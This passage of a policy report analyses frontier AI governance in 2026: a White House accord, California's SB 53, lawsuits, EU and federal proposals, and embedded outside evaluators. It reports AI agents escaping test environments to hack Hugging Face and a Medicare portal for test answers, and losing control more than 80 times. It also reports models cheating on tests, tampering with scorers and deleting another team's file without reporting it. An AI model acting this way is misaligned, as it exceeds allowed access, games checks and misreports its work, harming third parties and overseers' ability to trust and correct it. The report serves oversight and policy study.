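- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

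The accord's promises are easier to check than those companies made in 2023, such as "advancing AI safety research". Anyone will be able to ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the accord sets no date for finishing an audit, so a company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on 31 December. None of the accord's four points commits a company to pause if the audit goes badly.

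Everything in the agreement remains voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described the agreement as a start. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

Experience in other industries partly supports Pascal's criticism. Outside certification had no detectable effect on accidents at chemical plants. The nuclear industry's inspectors had the backing of a regulator that could close a plant, but auditors under the accord would have no comparable backing.

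Coverage is another weakness. Five of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index signed, but Mistral and the three Chinese companies did not. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign either, though both had signed the 2023 commitments.

### Calls for a joint slowdown

Several companies now say they would slow down if everyone did. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development within days of each other, and that the head of Google DeepMind has also said he would support a pause. The proposals would require well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time, on identical terms that others could verify. No company has offered to pause first. The proposals do not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

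Such statements commit a company to little while the conditions are unlikely to be met, and a company that only wanted its rivals to stop would make them too. A company would give better evidence of sincerity by supporting measures that could make the conditions achievable, such as inspections of its own training runs.

In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees urged the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They were asking for the ability to slow down, much like the "off switch" that Barnett and Scher proposed. The number of signatures shows that concern inside the companies extends beyond a few dissenters, but the signatories don't necessarily represent their colleagues and can't commit their employers to anything.

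Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported the call. He then proposed a law to carry it out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Developers would have to assess risks and accept both outside testing and evaluators inside their companies, and the government could block dangerous training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

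That charge is worth taking seriously, since large companies can afford evaluators more easily than small ones. But the proposal would bind Anthropic too, and it is much more specific than a call for everyone to stop. The effect of the waiting period would depend on how fast AI is improving. If a new generation of models takes six months to build, a 90-day wait would stretch the cycle to nine months and cut the pace by a third. If AI systems shortened the work to one month, the same wait would cut the pace by three-quarters. Both figures assume that developers make no progress while they wait, so the real slowdown would probably be smaller. The rule would therefore have the most effect when progress was fastest, but that is also when developers would be most tempted to break it and when those outside the law's reach would gain most from ignoring it.

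## Case reports: safety laws and the AI incidents of 2026

Unlike the White House accord, California's main AI safety law includes a penalty for companies that ignore it. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect at the start of 2026 and made frontier safety frameworks mandatory for the largest developers. Its first serious test came that July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

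### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. That is a hundred times the size at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training. Most of the duties apply only to *large* frontier developers, those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must:

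- *Publish a framework and follow it.* The framework describes how the company sets danger thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects model weights and manages the risks of models that only its own staff use.
- *Report on each new model.* On releasing a model, the company publishes a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the part outside evaluators played.
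- *Tell the state about internal use.* Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it picks, the company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.
- *Report critical safety incidents.* The company has 15 days from discovering one. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

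The law leaves the content of the framework almost entirely to the company. A developer must explain how it approaches thresholds, but no official decides how high they should be, so the law alone does little to raise the low scores auditors gave these frameworks. A company can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. A developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of the law, or about a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give staff an anonymous internal channel. According to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.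 The definition of danger is also narrow, because it uses the law's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage. An engineer who merely thought a test environment was leaky might struggle to show reasonable grounds for fearing harm on that scale.

Only the attorney general can sue for a breach of the main duties. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that fines depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation.

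*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, explains that the law lets companies design their own risk management because they have most of the technical expertise, while government bodies check what the companies say about it. The law is meant mainly to produce evidence that lawmakers can use later. This modest aim makes incident reporting one of the most important parts of the law.

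### Why the Hugging Face incident didn't count

OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July 2026. California later said in a court filing that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. They accessed five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on its other customers' models, data or applications.

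The state said this fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Comparing the event with the law's four kinds of critical safety incident shows why.

| What a developer must report | The Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that leads to death or injury | No injury |
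| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | Far below 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no injury |
| A model deceiving its developer to get past controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the last kind could have applied. It excludes tests designed to provoke such deception, but OpenAI was testing hacking skill, so the exclusion might not have applied. Someone would still have had to show that the models deceived OpenAI and that the episode revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer judges its own case first, and it has obvious reasons to decide that it need not report.

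Lowering the casualty threshold from 50 to one would not have changed the outcome, because there were no casualties. The law has no category for serious containment failures that happen to do little damage. Aviation learned a great deal from near misses like these.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said Governor Gavin Newsom had made a mistake in 2024 by vetoing SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and broader bill. Wiener has a reasonable case. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, such as a model acting autonomously without a user's request, even if nobody had been hurt. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the risk had "demonstrably" increased, but that argument would have been harder to make.

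Under either text, the reporting deadline starts when the developer learns of an incident, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time to report than one with good monitoring. OpenAI, for example, says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days after it happened. A reporting duty works best when developers are also required to monitor for incidents.

OpenAI itself asked for something similar on 21 August, when it called on California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor those models for serious incidents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's, and those hadn't triggered the law either. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 before it passed, so this was a real change of position, but it came after the company had suffered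 most of the embarrassment.

The proposed definition of a serious incident is narrow, covering only conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. The word "could" is useful because it might include failed attempts. But the definition would miss an agent that took over part of OpenAI's own network or switched off the software monitoring it, because neither would harm a third party. Those events may be better evidence of the danger of losing control than an agent breaking into someone else's systems for test answers. OpenAI also wanted stronger protection against models that get around a developer's internal security, but that would not in itself require developers to report such incidents.

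### What California alleges

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30. His office was also monitoring the rest of the industry, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026). That week Bonta called the work a "top priority", and Cheng (2026) reported in *California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic* that Anthropic was under scrutiny too.

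California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, knowing the models were dangerous. It says that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. It also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages.

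No court has ruled on the lawsuit's claims. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI has made an "extensive and transparent effort" since July, including detailed technical and independent reports.

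The complaint's most informative claim is that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had made 27 of these incidents public, according to Xinhua's report on the filing. If both figures are right, outsiders knew about only about a third of the cases. An admission to a law enforcement office is better evidence than most of what a complaint contains. However, the two sides may define losing control differently, and the incidents would be less alarming if they were minor lapses rather than intrusions.

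A formal investigation produced the figure. OpenAI voluntarily published more after July than many companies would have, but those publications left out most of the count. This is fairly strong evidence that a government with legal powers can learn things that auditors who depend on published documents cannot.

SB 53 played little visible part. The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, neither of which was written with AI in mind. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and carries a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. The total would depend mainly on how a court counted violations. If it counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. If it instead counted each of 100,000 misled customers, the total would be $500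 million.

Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and a judge to order changes in how the company operates. Taking away the profits from a violation makes it much easier to deter, according to the inspection condition from game theory. But Bonta filed 118 days after OpenAI's announcement, and a contested case can take years, so the models that attacked Hugging Face will probably be obsolete before a judge decides whether OpenAI tested them safely.

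### Did OpenAI follow its own framework?

A separate dispute concerns SB 53's central duty, which is to follow a published framework. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. Forlini reports that it commits the company to assessing each new model for offensive hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and giving it a tier from one to three in each category. Higher tiers bring stronger safeguards.

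In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit that watches AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year by not publishing the required assessments. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra since May. Forlini found no tiers in any of the documents released with those models.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. Its documents assessed the models against an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical" for hacking, the highest level. OpenAI described that policy as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit specific regulations. The Midas Project responded that the older policy has no assessment for loss of control, a danger that OpenAI's agents had just brought to wide attention.

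The published documents do not include the tiers, as anyone can check. That this breaks the law is still only an allegation, since neither the attorney general nor a court has said so. OpenAI might argue that it assigned the tiers privately, or that the older assessments amount to the same thing. The first argument looks weak, because SB 53 requires a developer to publish summaries of the assessments it makes under its framework, along with the results. The second might work for hacking and weapons but is harder to make for loss of control.

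Even if the Midas Project won completely, OpenAI would pay little. Three violations at the maximum penalty would total $3 million, or $12 million if each of the four missing categories counted separately for each of three models. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said of companies under SB 53, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." A developer that had never promised to assign tiers could not have broken that promise, so if regulators punish only broken promises, the easiest way to comply is to promise less.

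Without SB 53, the missing tiers would have been just another finding in a voluntary audit. The law gave an outside group a specific text to hold OpenAI to, and forced the company to answer for departing from it. Whether that makes a model safer depends on what the attorney general does.

### Australia finds out in September

In June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face incident, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

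The delay was between 63 and 121 days, depending on the exact dates, or four to eight times the 15 days that SB 53 allows for reporting a critical safety incident. But SB 53 would not have helped Australia much, because it requires reports to California and the breach involved no reported injury.

The dates alone can't show whether OpenAI failed to notice the breach or noticed it and failed to report it. If someone at OpenAI knew, a notification deadline with a penalty might have led the company to tell the Australian government in July. Otherwise, a deadline would have changed nothing, and the company needed better monitoring.

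Ordinary data breach laws are poorly suited to intrusions by runaway AI agents. They generally require the organisation that held the data to give notice, because it is usually the first to find out and intruders can't be expected to report themselves. With a runaway agent, the developer has the logs, knows which model was running and may be the only party able to tell that the intruder was software acting without instructions. A sensible rule would require the developer to notify the victim directly, wherever the victim is.

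The Medicare breach was part of a larger group of incidents that surfaced late. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Most were from May or June, so many of the warnings existed before the July attack on Hugging Face. If a law had required developers to look for escapes and report them promptly, a regulator might have seen the pattern in time to ask whether the test environment was fit for purpose. That might not have prevented the attack, but the possibility is the best argument these incidents provide for reporting near misses.

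### The European Union's powers

European regulators can impose much larger fines. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, 2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, which is too much to treat as a running cost, as it might treat California's $1 million.

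By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported, in a story relayed by Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, perhaps that month. Both had disclosed that agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

The investigations may run into a gap much like California's. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption puts such testing beyond the Commission's reach, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The exemption covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could say that an agent that got into another company's servers was being tested in real-world conditions. The companies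 could reply that they never meant to test anything there. Both readings are plausible, and the Act's large fines would not apply if the conduct is exempt.

California and the EU both built much of their law around the public release of models. That made sense when the main worry was what customers might do with them. The 2026 incidents happened before release, inside the developer, with models that often had fewer safeguards than the released versions. The complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company deliberately leaves out or removes protections during experiments and training. Developers can have good reasons to do this, since a test of a model's abilities is less informative if the model refuses to try, but it means that the models with the fewest safeguards receive the least legal scrutiny.

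### The order that stopped a release

On 12 June 2026, within days of the public release of Anthropic's Fable 5, the US Commerce Department used an export law to order the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, citing national security. This was the fastest government intervention of the year.

The order shows that the United States already has some power to stop the use of a frontier model and can use it within days, whereas California took almost four months to go to court after the Hugging Face announcement. Withdrawing access was technically simple because Anthropic runs its models on computers it controls. The same order would achieve little against a model whose weights anyone can download, because people would already have copies.

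The order did not last, and by November Anthropic had put a newer version, Fable 5.2, on general sale. The order also restricted who could use the models, not how safely Anthropic developed them. It did not stop training or research, and it would not have prevented the incidents at Hugging Face or Medicare, which both began in a developer's own tests. The government acted impressively fast, but export control is a poor substitute for a safety regulator. A company that wants to avoid such an order needs to know what evidence of safety would satisfy the government, and a rule about foreign access doesn't specify that.

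### What the federal proposals would add

As of 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, but none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

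The proposals differ in their other requirements. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Dario Amodei's plan overlaps with these bills and adds a waiting period between generations of models.

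The table matches the failures of 2026 with the proposals most likely to have helped.

| Failure | Most relevant proposal | What it would have needed to work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI learned of the attack from its victim | Evaluators inside the company (SAFE AI Act, Amodei) | Evaluators who watch experiments as they run, as well as finished models |
| No law required OpenAI to report the escape | OpenAI's own amendment to SB 53 | A wider definition, to include escapes within the developer's network |
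| The test environment could not hold the agents | Power to block dangerous training (Amodei) | A regulator that knew about the escapes in May and June |
| Hugging Face suffered from someone else's experiment | Liability to third parties (SAFE AI Act) | Damages large enough to affect how a company plans its tests |
| Risk tiers were missing from OpenAI's documents | Approval before release (MONITOR Act) | An agency willing to delay a release over missing assessments |

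Requiring approval before release, the most obvious way to give a regulator power, would not have prevented the two intrusions, because OpenAI had not released the agents responsible. Evaluators inside the company look more promising, but they depend on the company letting them see the right experiments. Also, 700 agents working at machine speed could do a lot of damage before a person read the logs.

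Liability doesn't require officials to foresee an accident. A developer that must pay for the damage its agents cause has a reason to build a stronger test environment, even if no rule requires one. Liability suits moderate harms such as the Hugging Face intrusion much better than catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it owns and there may be nobody to sue after the worst outcomes.

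The standard of proof for blocking a model could matter as much as the power to block it. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face incident would almost certainly not have met that standard. A government bound by it could not act on such warnings and would have to wait for an emergency, when a court hearing might be too slow. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. After criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic said that this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

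A low standard of evidence also has risks. If an official could block any model on suspicion, a government could use the power to favour one company or punish another, and careful developers would lose money to false alarms. As a compromise, officials could briefly suspend a model on modest evidence and a court could later decide whether to extend the suspension, so that a wrong decision would delay the model by weeks.

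Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If it became law in early 2027, they would begin in the second half of 2028. Many new models could arrive before then, since in 2026 OpenAI went from a preview of GPT-5.6 in June to GPT-6 Astra in September.

### Reading an incident record

Incidents are good at exposing gaps in laws and safeguards. SB 53 did not require a report of a harmless escape. A lawyer could have noticed this before July 2026, but the point would have sounded academic. Afterwards, the company that had opposed the law asked California to close the gap. One case was enough because a single counterexample disproves the claim that a safeguard always holds or that a law covers the obvious emergencies.

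Case reports are much worse at showing whether a measure reduces risk, because prevented accidents leave no record. If SB 53's framework duty led an engineer to fix a test environment in March, and that prevented an escape in April, no case report would credit the law. The same is true of the June order if it cut off access to models that someone abroad would have misused. Case reports are therefore biased against measures that prevent incidents without leaving a record.

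The number of incidents is also a misleading measure of safety. Suppose two developers each lose control of their agents 100 times in a year. One has good monitoring, detects 80 of the cases and publishes 27, while the other detects ten and publishes them all. The public record would make the second developer look almost three times as safe, and more honest too. To compare them fairly, a regulator would need to know how hard each one looks for incidents and how many tests it runs. Eighty losses of control would point to a broken system if they occurred in a thousand experiments, but might be a respectable result in ten million.

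SB 53 could eventually supply some of this information. According to the unofficial text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the Office of Emergency Services must publish, each year from January 2027, anonymised totals of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The companies' own reports are exempt from the state's public records law, which may make the companies more candid, as confidentiality did for inspectors at American nuclear plants. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, so the format could spread. But the totals will include only events that meet the law's definition of a critical safety incident. If the state keeps to its reading of the Hugging Face case, its first annual report could leave out most of the notable escapes of 2026.

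## Outside evaluators and the measured behaviour of released models

A developer's word is weak evidence of how hard it looks for incidents, and outside evaluation is supposed to supply better evidence. If a developer claims that its models can't yet do its researchers' jobs, for example, an organisation with no stake in the answer examines the models and records and publishes its own conclusion. The public then has to trust the evaluator instead of the company that profits from a reassuring answer.

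In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explained that it doesn't simply publish the evidence, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can read the confidential material and report their conclusions publicly.

### What evaluators need to see

Evaluators used to work mostly on models that were nearly ready for release. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 they covered deception, hacking and planning laboratory work. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming against their developers, thinks this comes too late. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether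 it monitors every internal use of a model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it does this kind of work, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations set out what credible evaluation would take in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). An embedded evaluator is one who works inside the company. The letter asks for:

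- access equal to that of senior staff who do similar work, including candid one-to-one conversations
- several evaluating organisations, who are free to disagree in public
- no payment that depends on the findings
- protection against lawsuits and loss of funding after an unflattering report
- publication of findings and evidence, with redactions only for reasons such as security, privacy and intellectual property

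Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan disagree about how dangerous AI is, but both signed, which shows that people can disagree about the size of a risk and still agree on who should be allowed to examine it.

### METR at Anthropic, four assessors at OpenAI

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each promised evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic announced on 15 October that six people from METR had started work with company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, each with its own task.

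Apollo Research has the broadest assignment among OpenAI's outside evaluators. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six Apollo staff will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for good results. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion.

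The table compares the two companies' terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | First assessment: how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | A separate, agreed task for each organisation |
| Veto | None | None over conclusions, but Transluce can't publish results on models that only OpenAI's staff use |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove any non-public information, and METR can disclose whether this affected its findings | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, and Apollo and Transluce can explain the effect |
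| Delay | First report came out a week after the work ended | OpenAI can ask for time before publication |
| Payment | None, but free use of AI models | None for Transluce, but OpenAI covers its computing costs |

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wanted a delay so that it could fix problems before assessors publish them. This is normal practice for software flaws, but it becomes a problem if the company can keep extending the delay.

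OpenAI's restrictions on access are more serious. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

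Mowshowitz quotes a further condition that bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can, however, disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm it. An employee with a concern might reasonably keep quiet under these rules.

Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It will examine at least one internal-only model but can publish results only on released ones. This restriction is unfortunate because the worst known incidents of 2026 involved models in testing. However, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company, will receive the full findings.

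Neither company meets all the conditions in the letter. Anthropic gives outside evaluators deeper access than OpenAI does but relies heavily on one organisation, while OpenAI has brought in more of them. Both arrangements still go well beyond the auditing that the White House accord calls for.

### What METR learned at Anthropic

METR spent eleven weeks on its first assessment, with a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a speedup of as little as 1.3 times or as much as 3 times. It guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

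The public can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. That is a legitimate concern in a race, but it would also apply to nearly everything worth knowing about an AI company's research.

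Even so, the access exposed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote privately. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

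A small difference matters here because Anthropic's promises to delay a model can apply once AI has probably doubled the pace of AI progress. If the overall pace has doubled and 80% of the increase is due to AI, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. The same calculation with METR's low and high figures gives 1.2 and 2.6. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said Anthropic might already have crossed its early warning threshold, which readers of the public report alone would have had little reason to suspect.

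### Government institutes

Government testers don't depend on developers for their funding, and they can draw on secret knowledge of weapons that a nonprofit shouldn't have. The UK AI Security Institute can read all of a model's reasoning and actions during its tests. In its hacking tests, a model counts as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope or breaks an explicit rule. All five frontier models the institute tested cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When asked afterwards, the models called their conduct wrong less than half the time.

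AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the automated monitor that reads the records can miss cases. NIST, the US standards agency, had a similar problem when it searched old test records for cheating. People confirmed each case the software flagged, but nobody could count the cases it overlooked.

Tests like these show what a model did in the test, but not how the developer trained it, whether anyone monitors it inside the company, or what the staff are worried about. AISI also relies on developers' cooperation, since Britain has no law requiring them to hand over their models. The European Commission does have the power to evaluate models, but that power may not cover research before release.

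An outside body can see more if companies agree. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. That is better coverage than either of the autumn arrangements, which each concern one company.

### Has scrutiny changed what companies do?

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, but found Anthropic's own evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response, and published both its original and updated reviews so that readers could compare them.

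The second example concerns a safeguard rather than a document. A METR review found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and OpenAI then expanded the monitoring. This is the best evidence so far that outside evaluation can improve safety as well as describe it. OpenAI might have acted anyway, given the pressure on it after July, but the review identified where changes were needed. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed to another assessment, which could show whether the expansion was enough.

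Incidents may change how AI companies behave more than outside evaluators do. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after recent misbehaviour by their models. Neither company needed an outside audit first, but companies can respond only to incidents they notice.

### Do better-governed companies release better-behaved models?

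If good governance works, companies with better safety practices should release models that behave better. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published test results for many developers' models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which made a rough comparison possible.

One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal while defeating its purpose, and crossing a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Gray Swan tests each model on 25 scenarios and runs every variant five times.

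The table lists the results next to the companies' grade points in the Future of Life Institute's index. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives the figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Company | Index grade | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
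| Google | 2.01 | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | 2.01 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| xAI | 0.65 | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

The grades seem at first to predict behaviour quite well. The two companies with the highest grades have the models with the lowest cheating rates, and xAI does badly on both measures.

If Neon represents Google, the two rankings match except that Anthropic and OpenAI swap places. But four companies can finish in only 24 different orders, and four of those match the index exactly or with one swap between neighbours, so chance alone would produce a match this good about 17% of the time. If Flash represents Google instead, Google comes last.

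The two Google results are the bigger problem. Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Neon, a wider gap than the one between Neon and Grok. A third Google model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, scored 18.6%, and its tracker entry is dated only six days before Neon's. Company policy can't explain differences that large between models from one company. The models' size, age and training presumably matter a great deal.

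The dates don't match either, because the index used evidence up to 3 June, before the Hugging Face incident, while Astra and Neon appeared in mid-November. OpenAI's low rate could be due more to what the company learned over the summer than to anything the graders saw. Money could also explain part of the pattern, since a rich company can afford both a large policy team and more work on its agents. Customers dislike agents that cheat, so a developer has good reason to stop the cheating even if it has no interest in catastrophic risk.

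Small differences deserve even less weight. A model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%, so a single scenario could account for the gap between Astra and Fable.

The results are therefore weak evidence that governance improves behaviour. Tests of several models from each company, before and after it changed its practices, would provide much stronger evidence.

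It is also unclear how much cheating on ordinary tasks indicates about catastrophic risk. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the view that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. According to InternetUA, an Anthropic study from August supports this view, because models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were also trying to cheat on a test. OpenAI now has the lowest measured rate of cheating, but that figure is for a released model, and the break-in happened before release.

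Gray Swan's tests of biological safeguards bear more directly on the risk of mass deaths. Attempts to get forbidden help with biological weapons succeeded 2.9% of the time against Astra and 6.2% against Neon. If attempts were independent and nobody closed the account, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts on Astra or 11 on Neon. The developer therefore also has to notice and stop attackers who keep trying, even though a single attempt is unlikely to succeed.

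### Models that recognise a test

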